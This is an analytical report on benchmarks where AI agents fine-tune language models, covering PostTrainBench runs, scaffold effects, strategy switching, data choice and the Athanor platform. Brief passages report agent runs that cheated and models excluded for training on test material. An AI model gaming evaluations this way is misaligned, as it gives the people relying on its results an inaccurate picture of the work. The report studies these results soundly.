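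With 3 hours and 57 minutes left, Opus 4.5 started again with 20,000 examples, one pass and a larger batch. This time training finished, but the test program could not load the model because preprocessor_config.json was missing. Opus 4.5 correctly worked out that the program needed this file of image settings, even for a text-only test, because Gemma 3 can also read images. It downloaded the file from the original model's page and ran the test again. The fine-tuned model solved 28.7% of 150 problems.

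In its last run, Opus 4.5 made two training passes over 30,000 examples, and the score rose from 43 to 56 problems out of 150 (37.3%). It submitted that model. The job took 104 turns and 9 hours 20 minutes, and the calls to Claude cost $4.62.

Some of the times printed in the log can't be right. The timer showed 48 minutes left before the final training run, and the job ended after 9 hours and 20 minutes, with 40 minutes left. That leaves eight minutes for training and testing, which would mean a speed about 17 times that of the first run. Rank and colleagues may have put some commands out of order when they condensed the log.

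A managed service would have removed some of these problems and left others. The table compares two of the services from earlier, on the assumption that they offered the model:

| Problem in the run | Hugging Face Jobs | Tinker |
|---|---|---|
| The training command timed out | Removed, because training runs on another machine; the agent must set the job's own time limit | Remains, because the training loop runs on the agent's computer |
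| The plan needed about 15 hours | Remains | Remains, unless the service trains faster |
| The test program could not load the model | Remains | Removed during the project, because the service generates the answers; it may return when someone downloads the weights |
| Finding data and removing test problems | Remains | Remains |
| Deciding how much data to keep | Remains | Remains |

Training services are good at solving problems like the missing file, but Opus 4.5 lost little time to it. The oversized plan used up more than half of the ten hours. Neither service would have prevented that plan, but Hugging Face's skill might have, because an agent has to estimate a job's length before it can follow the skill's advice on time limits.

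A training service could have cost less, however, because an agent's own GPU is billed even when it sits idle while the agent reads web pages and fixes scripts. Rank and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour, so the 9 hours and 20 minutes cost about $23 to $28, five or six times as much as the calls to Claude. The failed run alone used $14 to $17 of GPU time. In Fastino's ARC-Challenge run on Tinker, the agent's tokens were the larger cost.

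### Ten hours that few agents use

Most agents stopped well before the time limit. At medium reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex finished a job in 53 minutes on average and scored 13.8%. At high effort, it took 1 hour and 39 minutes, used 2.8 times as many tokens and scored 17.8%. But GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score fell from 19.7% at medium effort to 17.2% at high effort, even though it used almost twice as many tokens. Rank and colleagues think this happened because the longer runs forced the agent to compress its record of earlier work more often.

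More time helped, up to a point. With a limit of one hour, agents scored about 10% to 12%. Opus 4.5 stopped improving at about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten hours. Rank and colleagues tried a limit of 20 hours but abandoned it because the agents often quit before the tenth hour. PostTrainBench now has separate entries for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in which a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped early.

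Spending more on the agent did not guarantee a better model either. For what appears to be a full set of 28 jobs, Opus 4.6 cost $600 to $750 in API charges, while GPT-5.2 cost less than $35 and scored only 1.8 points lower. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max cost the most, at about $910, but its average score was 7.4%, just below that of the untrained models.

### The same model in a different scaffold

With the same GPU and time limit, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, and 7.7% in OpenCode, which works with models from many companies. The OpenCode score was almost exactly the untrained models' average. In OpenCode, its AIME and BFCL scores were identical to the untrained models' scores, so those jobs probably produced no valid new model. On HumanEval, training lowered the score from 12.8% to 5.8%.

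The comparison with two other models makes OpenCode look much less important:

| Model | In its developer's scaffold | In OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% | 17.3% |

The OpenCode scores come from single runs. Gemini 3 Pro's three runs in Google's scaffold had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so a difference of 3.2 points could be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro took second place in March using OpenCode, so the scaffold is good enough. The problem seems to be how GPT-5.1 Codex Max worked with it. In the AutoTrainess experiments, GPT-5.4 lost only 3.5 points from the same switch.

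The language model matters at least as much. In Claude Code, Qwen3 Max averaged 7.4%, compared with 9.9% for Sonnet 4.5, 17.1% for Opus 4.5 and 23.2% for Opus 4.6. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs ended after 30 minutes to three hours without usable weights. Claude Code gave all four models the same tools for reading files and running commands, so the spread of almost 16 points comes mainly from the models and from luck.

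The 3.7-point gain from AutoTrainess's tools also warrants some caution, because two teams got results three points apart for what should be nearly the same agent without them. The AutoTrainess paper reports 23.2% for GPT-5.4 in Codex, while Rank and colleagues measured 20.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

### Building a reinforcement learning pipeline

Every agent in PostTrainBench used SFT as its main method, and only some Claude models tried RL. An agent can do well on such a benchmark without building an RL pipeline, which is harder. *Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) tests that skill with six tasks. Its code was released as part of RD-Agent, Microsoft's open-source software for automating research and development.

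The tasks have three levels, each requiring the pipeline to do more. At the lowest level, the agent trains a model on fixed problems, and a rule scores the answers. At the highest, the model learns by acting in an environment over many moves, and the pipeline must keep collecting new attempts as the weights change. Prime Intellect sells this loop ready-made in Lab, but here the agent has to design it and get it running. The agent works in an isolated folder and can submit models for grading as it goes. The benchmark software records each submission and code change.

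The best result came on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the model reads a description of a room and types commands to find, clean or heat things. One agent raised the model's success rate from 5.97% to 93.28%. If the test was ALFWorld's standard set of 134 games in unfamiliar rooms, the model went from completing 8 games to completing 125. That gain is far too large to be luck, and knowing the right format for commands would not be enough to complete a task of many steps.

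The agent ran a round of SFT and then GRPO on fresh attempts. Without SFT, GRPO would have wasted most of its early attempts, because at a success rate of 6%, only about 39% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success, even if all the games were equally hard. Chen and colleagues call this an RL-only agent, but the rise to 93.28% includes the gain from SFT, so RL contributed less than the full rise.

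ALFWorld was the only one of the six tasks on which RL with fresh attempts produced the best final model. On DeepSearchQA, which requires the model to search for information to answer questions, the best gain was 2.75 points, which Chen and colleagues put within the noise of the test. The differences between the two tasks probably matter. ALFWorld's household simulator is fast, costs almost nothing to run and can check exactly whether a task, such as heating an egg, is complete. Searching for information takes longer, and a model can do nearly everything right and still get no reward because one fact in its answer is wrong.

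The results also depended heavily on which language model did the engineering. Chen and colleagues tested five agent systems with six language models. In one agent system, switching the language model changed the improvement on an interactive task from almost nothing to 78 points. That spread is much wider than in PostTrainBench, partly because PostTrainBench averages results over 28 jobs. An RL pipeline also has more ways to fail completely. An SFT script with a poor learning rate still produces a somewhat better model, but an RL loop that never passes the new weights to the program generating answers can run for hours and keep collecting answers from the old model.

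## Which data and methods agents choose, and whether they change course

An agent can carry out a training plan if it can install software, fit a model into memory and recover from a crash. To direct a fine-tuning project, it must also choose data and a method that suit the task, and abandon them when the results are poor. PostTrainBench's prompt gives agents "complete freedom" over data sources and training methods, and Rank and colleagues went through the agents' training scripts to see how they used that freedom.

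### SFT by default

Every agent used SFT as its main method. The only form of RL in the scripts was GRPO, and only Claude models used it. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its jobs, or about nine of the 28 in its single run. Opus 4.6 used it in 3%, or two or three of the 84 jobs across its three runs.

Both models ran SFT first and then GRPO, with a simple check for the correct answer as the reward. Sonnet's choice of method depended on the task. It used GRPO only on AIME, GSM8K, GPQA and HumanEval, where a program can check the answers, and made the only attempt at DPO on the writing test, where no such check exists.

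The models Sonnet trained averaged 16.4%, against 23.2% for Opus's, and scored lower than Opus's on three of the four tests where Sonnet used GRPO. On HumanEval, though, Sonnet's 42.4% was the best score of any agent in March. The two Claude models differ in too many ways for these scores to show what GRPO contributed, but the results are a reason not to treat an agent's use of a more advanced method as a sign of better judgement.

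Agents seem to choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning out of habit. GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA in nearly every task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred full fine-tuning in about two-thirds of its tasks. In over half its scripts, Kimi K2.5 used a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to four bits. Memory limits don't explain these choices, since GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA even on the smallest base model, where full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per parameter takes only about 27 of the H100's 80 gigabytes.

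Agents revised their training scripts. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight or more versions per task, and GPT-5.3 Codex wrote one or two. Some folders contained versions up to train_v10.py. Most new versions kept SFT as the training method and changed the data preparation, the hyperparameters or the format of the answers.

### 74 changes in 3,557 pairs

Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, measured how often agents change course. They sorted each change between training runs into strategy (algorithm, data source or order of stages) or execution. For an agent that never leaves its first strategy, the distance to the best possible score then splits in two:

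best possible score − agent's score = (best possible score − best score with the first strategy) + (best score with the first strategy − agent's score)

The first bracket is the strategy gap and the second is the execution gap. Suppose the best possible score is 70, the best that SFT can reach is 60, and an agent using SFT gets 45. The strategy gap is then 10 points and the execution gap is 15. Better tuning can recover the 15 points, but the agent can't gain the other 10 without trying something other than SFT. The formula explains why an agent can work for ten hours and still fall short, though it can't be calculated exactly because nobody knows the two "best" scores for a real job.

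Lim and colleagues applied the distinction to 1,338 PostTrainBench jobs run by 20 combinations of model and scaffold. Agents started at least one training run in 900 of the jobs, and 5,111 runs in total. The team could identify the training algorithm in 4,378 runs, which gave 3,557 pairs of successive runs to compare. The strategy changed in 74 of those pairs, or 2.1%. The agent changed the data source in 38 pairs, the algorithm in 35 and the training stages in one.

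| Scaffold | Usual first method | Changes of strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Full SFT, 71.9% of jobs | 54 of 1,203 (4.5%) |
| Codex CLI | LoRA or similar, 89.5% | 15 of 943 (1.6%) |
| OpenCode | Full SFT, 66.4% | 5 of 1,411 (0.4%) |

The training method tried first depended heavily on the agent. In all 28 pairings of test and base model, Claude Code chose full SFT more often than Codex CLI, which more often chose LoRA or related methods. If the agents had been fitting the method to the task, they should have agreed more often.

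The 2.1% depends on a narrow definition of a data source. Lim and colleagues label training data only as curated, self-generated or mixed. By their count, an agent that replaces one public dataset with a completely different one hasn't changed its strategy, although many engineers would call that a major change. They could also trace the origin of the data in only 1,401 pairs. The 38 changes of source are 2.7% of those, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher than 2.1%. On the other hand, they count a switch from full SFT to LoRA as a change of strategy, which is generous.

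Rarely changing strategy can be reasonable when results are already good. Claude Code never changed strategy in 171 pairs on BFCL, the function-calling test, but the models it trained there averaged 86%, so it had little reason to. On AIME, where its models averaged about 5%, it changed strategy in 10.6% of pairs. Codex CLI's low rate on AIME is much harder to justify, because it changed strategy in only 2.5% of pairs even though its models averaged about 1%.

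Agents' changes of algorithm had mixed results. One switch from SFT to DPO raised a Gemma model's score on the writing test from about 8% to 16.7%. Another lowered a SmolLM3 model's score on a similar local test from 0.539 to 0.478. Of the 35 changes of algorithm, 15 were returns to SFT. Chen and colleagues had found that RL with fresh attempts gave the best final model on only one of their six tasks, so an agent with ten hours and one GPU can have good reasons to stay with SFT. But agents rarely tested whether another algorithm would work better. Only 16 of the 900 jobs with any training include a change of algorithm.

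Lim and colleagues also call the agents reliable executors. That description fits the agents that got as far as training, which averaged 5.7 runs per job. But in 438 of the 1,338 jobs, about a third, the team could not verify that the agent had started any training run.

### A journal, a skill library and an evaluator

An agent might stick to its plan because it doesn't know what else to try or has lost track of what has already failed. Lim and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, three kinds of help:

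- An experiment journal keeps plans, scores and lessons in one place, so that they survive when the scaffold compresses a long conversation.
- A skill library holds advice distilled from 908 documents about open-source training software, including known pitfalls and ways to diagnose an RL run that fails without an error message.
- An evaluator, a second copy of the same agent, studies each new checkpoint on request and suggests what to do next.

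The agent trained Qwen3-1.7B for GSM8K, HumanEval and AIME, with ten hours on four Nvidia A800 GPUs and three runs per test. AIME has only 30 problems, so each model got eight attempts at each one and passed it if any attempt was right.

| | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.84 | 5.48 | 0.00 | 5.44 |
| Opus 4.6 alone | 64.70 | 32.00 | 3.33 | 33.34 |
| Opus 4.6 with all the help | 77.30 | 62.80 | 5.55 | 48.55 |
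| Official instruct model | 88.70 | 66.46 | 33.33 | 62.83 |

(The 5.55 follows from the other scores in its row.) The whole gap between the base model and the official model is 62.83 − 5.44 = 57.39 points. The share that the agent closed is therefore

- alone: (33.34 − 5.44) / 57.39 = 27.90 / 57.39 = 48.6%
- with the help: (48.55 − 5.44) / 57.39 = 43.11 / 57.39 = 75.1%

About two-thirds of the improvement comes from HumanEval, where the agent's scores without help varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points. The evaluator mattered most. Without it, the agent closed only 56.8% of the gap, compared with about 66% without either the journal or the skills. With help, the agent also used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens, so some of the gain may come from doing more work rather than from the added knowledge.

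The evaluator's help hardly changed the agent's plan. In one sample run per test, the agent carried out all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution, such as a different output format or reward, but none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. On HumanEval, the evaluator recommended RL in 11 of 14 rounds. SFT had levelled off, according to the journal, and one of the evaluator's notes began "ABANDON FURTHER SFT". The agent wrote scripts for GRPO but never launched them, and ran 14 versions of SFT instead.

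The count of 0 out of 21 overstates the evidence, because Lim and colleagues counted a suggestion again each time the evaluator repeated it. The 11 suggestions from HumanEval are essentially one piece of advice that the agent ignored 11 times, and the three from AIME are all the same idea, to add a round of SFT before GRPO. The independent evidence is closer to three runs in which the agent didn't change course than to 21 separate refusals.

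The AIME run also shows that the agent can start with RL on its own. Claude Code usually starts with SFT, but in this run it used GRPO throughout and would not add SFT, just as the HumanEval agent would not move away from SFT. The agent seems more inclined to stay with its first method than to favor any particular one.

The HumanEval agent may not have lost much by ignoring the advice. Its SFT runs levelled off at 102 or 103 of 164 problems (about 62.5%), close to the official model's 66.46%. When Lim and colleagues later made the agent use RL in a different HumanEval run, it finished at 62.8%.

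### More tokens, same plan

Lim and colleagues also plotted scores against the number of tokens the agent had used, to see whether it would reconsider its plan if given more. The agent spent the later tokens on small adjustments to the plan it already had. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the tokens, and the remaining 11 million or so added 2.1 points. On HumanEval, the score rose 51.8 points in the first half and 9.8 in the second. On AIME, the agent solved one more problem with roughly 14 million extra tokens, which could easily be luck.

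This is weaker evidence than the test with the journal and the evaluator, because returns diminish in almost any search, even a good one, and the team tracked the tokens the agent happened to use instead of running it at several levels of reasoning effort. The curves do show that running longer does not by itself lead the agent to a better strategy, at least for Opus 4.6 within ten hours.

### A person tells the agent to switch

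In the AIME runs, Lim and colleagues then gave the decision to a human reviewer, who read the agent's plan before training began. In one run, the agent proposed SFT on 10,000 to 30,000 examples. The reviewer told it to use SFT only to teach the answer format and to spend most of the time on RL. The agent rewrote the plan, found that the base model could already produce the format, and skipped SFT. It could carry out a strategy it hadn't proposed, and even improve on the instructions.

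The agent then got stuck in the new strategy. Scores peaked early, and most later training runs scored zero. The agent kept adjusting the learning rate and another RL setting, retried approaches already listed as failures in the journal, and never went back to its best checkpoint.

An instruction in the middle of a run worked better. For each test, Lim and colleagues restarted one finished run from a checkpoint partway through and told the agent to switch to a method they named. The agent had only the time that had remained at that checkpoint. In another copy of each run, they asked the agent to reconsider its strategy without naming an alternative.

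| | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own continuation | 47.76% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Asked to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Told to switch | 65.20% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Average of three other runs with no instruction | 77.30% | 62.80% | about 1.7 of 30 |

On GSM8K, the agent had done five more SFT runs after the first on its own. When told to switch to GRPO, it finished 17.44 points higher. On HumanEval, it first trained the model on its own programs that passed their tests, then used GRPO with the tests as the reward, and gained 10.8 points. The AIME gain of two problems is too small to mean much. When only asked to reconsider, the agent kept SFT every time. It switched to LoRA in the AIME run, but only because an earlier training run was still occupying the GPUs.

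The last row of the table, which comes from the earlier experiment, makes the 17.44 points less impressive. Those runs had the same agent, help, base model and computing budget, but nobody told the agent to switch. They averaged 77.30% on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The run that Lim and colleagues chose was far below that average before they told the agent to switch, and still below it afterwards. On the other two tests, the instruction raised poor scores to about the usual level. Lim and colleagues picked the runs at random, so they may have happened to pick a poor one.

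The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent in a bad run can fail to recover even when a better method is available, but it gives little support for the claim that RL beats a run that is going well. The team also chose when to switch methods, and which new method to use, after seeing how each run had ended, which nobody supervising a live run could do.

### One older agent and one small model

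All of these interventions used Opus 4.6 and a base model with 1.7 billion parameters. A model that small solves almost no AIME problems, so GRPO has few successes to reinforce, and switching to RL is less attractive than with a stronger model. Larger base models could widen the strategy gap.

Lim and colleagues tried three later Claude models, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but left them out because their results varied too much or they trained on test material. Fable 5's best HumanEval run reached 54.3%, compared with an average of 32.0% for Opus 4.6 without help. Its largest gain came after it changed the share of its own verified answers in the training data. In an AIME run, it spent about 72% of its time working out why training was slow. Nobody has yet repeated the experiments with the evaluator or the mid-run instruction on these three models, so they may not refuse in the same way.

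Some side experiments also show how much execution still matters. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model running in Claude Code, trained Qwen3-4B for AIME in two runs with full SFT. The two resulting models solved one and two of the 30 problems. GLM-5.2 then found that a settings file was cutting every answer off at 2,048 tokens. With the limit corrected, both models solved seven. This fix required no change of strategy and improved AIME results more than the switch to GRPO did, though with a bigger base model.

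### Choosing data when the pipeline is fixed

A customer of a managed training service often can't change the method, so the choices left are mostly about data, and Lim and colleagues' labels cover little of that. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested agents under similar conditions. Their pipeline always runs one pass of SFT with LoRA. In each of five rounds, the agent chooses up to 40,000 examples from public datasets on Hugging Face, the checkpoint to start from, and five settings: the learning rate, LoRA rank, batch size, maximum length and warm-up. It gets about 30 minutes and $3 of its own model's time per round.

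In Wang and colleagues' study, an agent tries to improve one model at maths, science, medicine, finance and code together. After each round, the agent sees the model's scores and wrong answers on one set of questions, but the reported results come from a different set that it never sees. The agent also keeps a file of principles for choosing data. It must either mark each principle as a guess or cite the change in score that supports it, and the software checks the citation against the records.

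Each agent worked on three base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On the hidden questions, Claude Code with Opus 5 raised the average score by 2.3 points, using the checkpoint with the best visible scores. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol raised it by 0.6 points, and CheetahClaw, an open-source scaffold, lowered it by 0.3 with a DeepSeek model. Nearly all of Claude Code's gain came from two of the base models, and about three-quarters came from Ministral-3-3B alone.

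The table compares the strongest agent on each base model with a version in which the agent still found and downloaded the datasets, but a person made the final selection of examples.

| Base model and version | Maths | Science | Medicine | Finance | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 65.3 | 31.9 | 39.4 | 24.5 | 65.0 | 45.2 |
| Claude Code | 61.0 | 33.3 | 43.7 | 24.5 | 71.9 | 46.9 |
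| Person selects | 72.5 | 25.9 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 66.0 | 46.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B, before | 38.9 | 27.7 | 23.7 | 17.6 | 26.7 | 26.9 |
| Claude Code | 34.6 | 29.0 | 38.5 | 19.6 | 39.3 | 32.2 |
| Person selects | 65.7 | 19.7 | 39.7 | 20.0 | 50.5 | 39.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, before | 71.1 | 22.7 | 32.4 | 18.3 | 48.0 | 38.5 |
| Codex | 69.5 | 24.9 | 30.4 | 19.0 | 49.9 | 38.7 |
| Person selects | 68.0 | 24.4 | 32.9 | 24.3 | 48.9 | 39.7 |

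The agents usually raised scores in medicine and code and lowered them in maths. The largest gain, in medicine on Ministral, came partly from learning the answer format, because before fine-tuning the model often failed to end its answer with the letter of an option. The science test has four options per question, and most scores on it are too close to the 25% expected from guessing to support strong conclusions.

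The person's choice of data made the biggest difference in maths. Ministral's score rose by almost 27 points with the data the person chose and fell by about four with Claude Code's selection. With Qwen, though, the person did no better than the agent on average, and with Olmo the person was only about a point ahead. These results suggest that human judgement about data sometimes helps a great deal, but that it is hard to predict when.

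### Tastes in data, and second thoughts

Like the choice of LoRA, the choice of data depends on the agent. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between two runs by dividing the number of datasets that both used by the number that either used. Two runs by the same agent averaged 0.24, about the score of two lists of ten datasets with four in common. Two runs by different agents averaged 0.07, slightly above the score of two such lists with one in common. Changing the base model made almost no difference. Claude Code preferred newer collections with long worked reasoning, while Codex and CheetahClaw stayed with older ones, some from 2023.

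In 49 of 50 logged rounds, the agent chose its training set without opening a single full example. In one of those rounds, Codex chose 25,908 examples. The agents had only 30 minutes and could see statistics and short previews, but short previews don't show whether the end of a long solution is correct.

Even so, the agents did change course here. When Claude Code fine-tuned Olmo, it filled its first maths dataset with short solutions to fit more examples within the token limit. Olmo had been getting its maths right by reasoning at length, and its score fell by 20.1 points. The agent read this evidence correctly. In the next round it went back to the base model, replaced the short solutions with long reasoning, and brought the score above its starting point with a seventh as many examples. This wouldn't count as a change of strategy under Lim and colleagues' definition, because both datasets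 were curated and both runs used SFT.

After Claude Code's second round of fine-tuning Ministral, the model scored 7.8 points below the base model in medicine. Claude Code returned to the checkpoint from round 1 and rebuilt its medical data. The resulting model scored 17.4 points above the base model in medicine and at least matched it in every other subject. In Wang and colleagues' setup, the agent can name a starting checkpoint in every round's settings file, so returning to an earlier one is a standard option. An agent on a bare GPU can also go back, but nothing prompts it to.

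In seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model, an earlier checkpoint had better visible scores than the last one. Rounds 4 and 5 on Ministral kept the gains in medicine and code, but maths scores fell. A user who takes the latest checkpoint by default will therefore often get a worse model than the agent had already made. Agents also looked for fewer new datasets as a run went on.

Wang and colleagues also found that picking the best round separately for each subject would have added 2.0 points on average. Luck could explain most of that gain. The highest of five scores that differ only by chance will be, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above their mean, and most scores in this experiment varied by one to three points between repeats.

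### Building the switch into the system

Lim and colleagues suggest two remedies. Scaffolds could require the agent to decide after every test whether to continue or switch. Developers could also train models on pairs of runs that split at the same checkpoint, where one run continued and the other switched.

Some evidence suggests that written procedures lead agents to try a wider range of training methods. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, working with their AutoTrainess instructions, first got the answer format right, then midway through a run began trying DPO-style training and training models on their own outputs. It still strongly preferred continuing from its best checkpoint to restarting from the base model with new data. Trying more methods also didn't always help. Annealing, a finishing stage that usually lowers the learning rate on selected data, brought an improvement in only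 5 of 119 attempts.

Researchers can also train the agent's own model. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, turned published research into 281 practice jobs and recorded stronger agents working on them. They discarded runs that cheated, brought no improvement, or kept changing the recipe without looking at specific failures. Fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, on the remaining 324 runs raised its PostTrainBench score as an agent from 13.08 to 29.95. This is a large gain, but the agent had less to decide than usual because Gao and colleagues had already downloaded datasets that other agents had used on the benchmark.

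*TrainExplorer* (2026), from Alibaba and several Chinese universities, goes furthest in making the agent consider alternatives. The system runs GLM-5.2 inside Claude Code and divides the work among several agents:

1. A planning agent searches a library of more than 300 research papers on datasets and training methods. It lists several candidates for each part of the job, such as data selection, data synthesis, SFT or RL.
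2. An idea agent picks an earlier version of the training pipeline and proposes one change to it.
3. A builder agent writes the code for that change, leaves everything else as it was, and runs the training and the test.
4. A critic agent compares the new model with the earlier one, question by question, and records what the change did.

The last three steps then repeat. Changing one part at a time addresses a common weakness of agents' experiments. If an agent adds new data and changes the training settings in the same run, it can't tell from a better score which change helped.

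TrainExplorer, which also ran GLM-5.2, scored 39.02 on PostTrainBench, compared with 31.70 for GLM-5.2 in ordinary Claude Code and 36.23 for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. It closed 72% of the gap between the base models and the official ones, while GLM-5.2 in Claude Code closed 55%. Nearly half of the 7.32-point improvement over Claude Code comes from BFCL, where the average rose from 47.92% to 92.00%. Claude Code scored 94% there with one base model and between 31% and 35% with the other three. Such uneven results usually come from failed runs, so TrainExplorer probably helped on BFCL by making execution more reliable. The other four points or so are spread over all six remaining tests, which is more consistent with a broader search.

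TrainExplorer changed its training objective or data source from one run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.49% for Claude Code. Lim and colleagues define a change differently, so their 2.1% can't be compared with the 37.5%. Some of TrainExplorer's higher rate is automatic, because the system has to change one part of the pipeline every time and the planning agent has already supplied a list of alternatives.

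It is less certain whether the switching produced the higher scores. With Qwen3-1.7B, the full system scored 37.77, compared with 33.03 for ordinary Claude Code. The system scored 32.51 without the planning step and 34.22 without the rule of one change at a time. Neither the planning step nor the rule did much by itself, so a list of alternatives seems to help only if the agent can tell which of them worked.

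TrainExplorer also kept improving later in a run. On AIME, its best score rose from 13.33% after five hours to 33.33% after ten, while Claude Code stopped improving by the fifth hour. When the team tested each finished model three more times, the average was no higher than 26.67% for any base model, so the last part of that rise was probably luck.

The problem did shrink, but people had solved part of it in advance by screening the papers, dividing the pipeline into parts and making every round begin with a proposed change. GLM-5.2 still had to choose among the candidates and interpret the results, and it did this well enough to beat a stronger model in an ordinary scaffold by 2.79 points. It didn't have to decide to reconsider its approach, a step that Opus 4.6 repeatedly did not take.

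## How far agents get when a platform handles execution

An agent on a bare GPU loses time to engineering chores. If these chores hold agents back, removing them should let agents get much further. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a large trial of this idea. The researchers built a platform at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and gave four agents 32 GPUs and more than four days. The agents turned a base model into a general assistant that scored about as well as Alibaba's official version.

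### Four commands and a set of starter programs

Each agent runs in Claude Code on its own server with eight GPUs. It writes and edits its own programs, and it reaches the GPUs through a command-line tool with four main commands:

- job runs a program on the GPUs, such as a training run or a script that collects answers from a checkpoint.
- eval scores a checkpoint on the development tests and returns every graded answer along with the scores.
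- data brings in a dataset, after the platform has removed rows that overlap with the tests.
- artifact saves a checkpoint or submits it as the agent's final model.

The commands return immediately, so an agent can run several experiments at the same time. When one finishes, the platform sends the result to the agent's session. A job keeps running even if the session ends. The platform also records the code, data and earlier checkpoints used to produce each new checkpoint. The agents can read one another's files and results and load one another's checkpoints.

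Zhou and colleagues also supplied starter programs for building datasets, SFT, GRPO, RL in interactive environments, distillation from the team's own checkpoints, and merging, which combines the weights of several models into one. Two more programs create training examples, one by generating logic puzzles and the other by replaying expert games of ALFWorld, the simulated household. The agents could edit or replace any of these programs.

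Authority over the project is split three ways:

| | Decides | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Data, method, settings, merges, when to test, which checkpoint to submit | Can't see the hidden tests, change the test program, or call or download another model |
| Platform | Nothing about the research; it runs jobs, scores checkpoints and keeps records | Doesn't choose a direction, approve experiments or interpret results |
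| Operator (a person, or an agent acting for one) | The goal, the tests, the rule for picking the final model, the length of the campaign | Gives no research advice |

The agents' one-sentence goal was to train a model from Qwen3-4B-Base and raise its development score as high as possible. They could also see the official instruct model's scores, which gave them a level to aim for.

### 104 hours

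All four agents ran Claude Opus 5.5. The development tests cover competition maths, logic puzzles, programming, general knowledge, instruction following and ALFWorld. The total score is the plain average of the six. Each test has a hidden counterpart with different questions on the same skill. The agents didn't know the hidden tests existed.

The campaign ran for 104 hours on four servers with eight GPUs each, a total of 3,328 GPU-hours. Zhou and colleagues counted 3,315 of these as available, and jobs held the GPUs for 3,086. At a typical rental price of $3.49 per GPU-hour, those 3,086 hours would cost about $10,800. The agents' tokens cost $1,074, or 9% of the campaign's total of about $11,800.

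Zhou and colleagues scored the models under two protocols. The agents worked with the first, which allows answers of up to 16,384 tokens in maths, logic and programming. On every test except maths, the model under this protocol always writes its most likely next token. They added the second protocol after the campaign. It allows up to 32,768 tokens on most tests and picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, with the same settings for every model.

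| Model | Development, campaign protocol | Hidden, campaign protocol | Development, final | Hidden, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.1 | 8.7 | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| Starter code, unchanged | 36.4 | 20.4 | not measured | not measured |
| The team's model | 66.1 | 46.7 | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Official instruct model | 66.4 | 48.0 | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Official reasoning model | 56.8 | 41.0 | 80.5 | 63.0 |

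### "Matches or surpasses"

Zhou and colleagues wrote that the team's model "matches or surpasses" the official instruct model on average, but the evidence supports only "matches". In the final measurement, the team's model scored 0.8 points higher on the development tests (95% confidence interval −0.8 to +2.4) and 0.3 points higher on the hidden tests (−2.0 to +2.6), so either model could be the better one. Under the campaign protocol, the team's model scored 0.3 points lower on the development tests and 1.3 points lower on the hidden tests, and the interval for the hidden tests again includes zero.

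Which of the two models ranks higher therefore depends on the scoring rules. Zhou and colleagues had a good reason to change the rules, because Alibaba's reasoning models often ran out of tokens before they answered. But the team's model also writes out its reasoning, so it benefited too. Its hidden score rose by 1.5 points, while the official instruct model's fell by 0.1. The biggest change was in general knowledge, where the token limit quadrupled and the team's score rose from 36.0 to 43.3. The new rules don't seem to have put the official instruct model at a disadvantage, since it scored 66.4 and 47.5 with Alibaba's recommended settings.

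The team's model reasons at length, so Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size is the more natural comparison. With enough tokens to finish its answers, Alibaba's model scores 13.2 points higher than the team's on the development tests and 14.8 points higher on the hidden ones.

The averages also conceal two quite different models. These are the hidden scores from the final measurement:

| Skill | The team's model | Official instruct model | Difference |
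|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 33.3 | 42.5 | −9.2 |
| Logic | 62.5 | 77.7 | −15.2 |
| Programming | 37.9 | 33.6 | +4.3 |
| General knowledge | 43.3 | 36.5 | +6.8 |
| Instruction following | 37.6 | 30.3 | +7.3 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 74.7 | 66.8 | +7.9 |

Without ALFWorld, the team's model would trail by 1.2 points on the hidden tests and 1.8 on the development tests. The agents knew that ALFWorld was one of their six tests, and they had a starter program for turning its expert games into training data. Alibaba probably had no reason to prepare for that game. But the model's skill carried over to two types of household task that the agents had never trained it on, so it learned more than memorized moves.

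A single evaluation can also overstate a model's performance by chance. The best single score in the campaign was 66.9, but Zhou and colleagues reported the submitted model's average over three evaluations, 66.1. The agents noticed the problem themselves and, from the second day, retested 23 of their best checkpoints. On average, 19 did worse than in their first test.

### What the starter code achieved alone

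The starter code with its default settings, and no research by any agent, raised the development score from 16.1 to 36.4. The team's total gain was 50.0 points, so the unmodified code accounts for

(36.4 − 16.1) / (66.1 − 16.1) = 20.3 / 50.0 = 41%

On the hidden tests the share is 11.7 / 38.0 = 31%.

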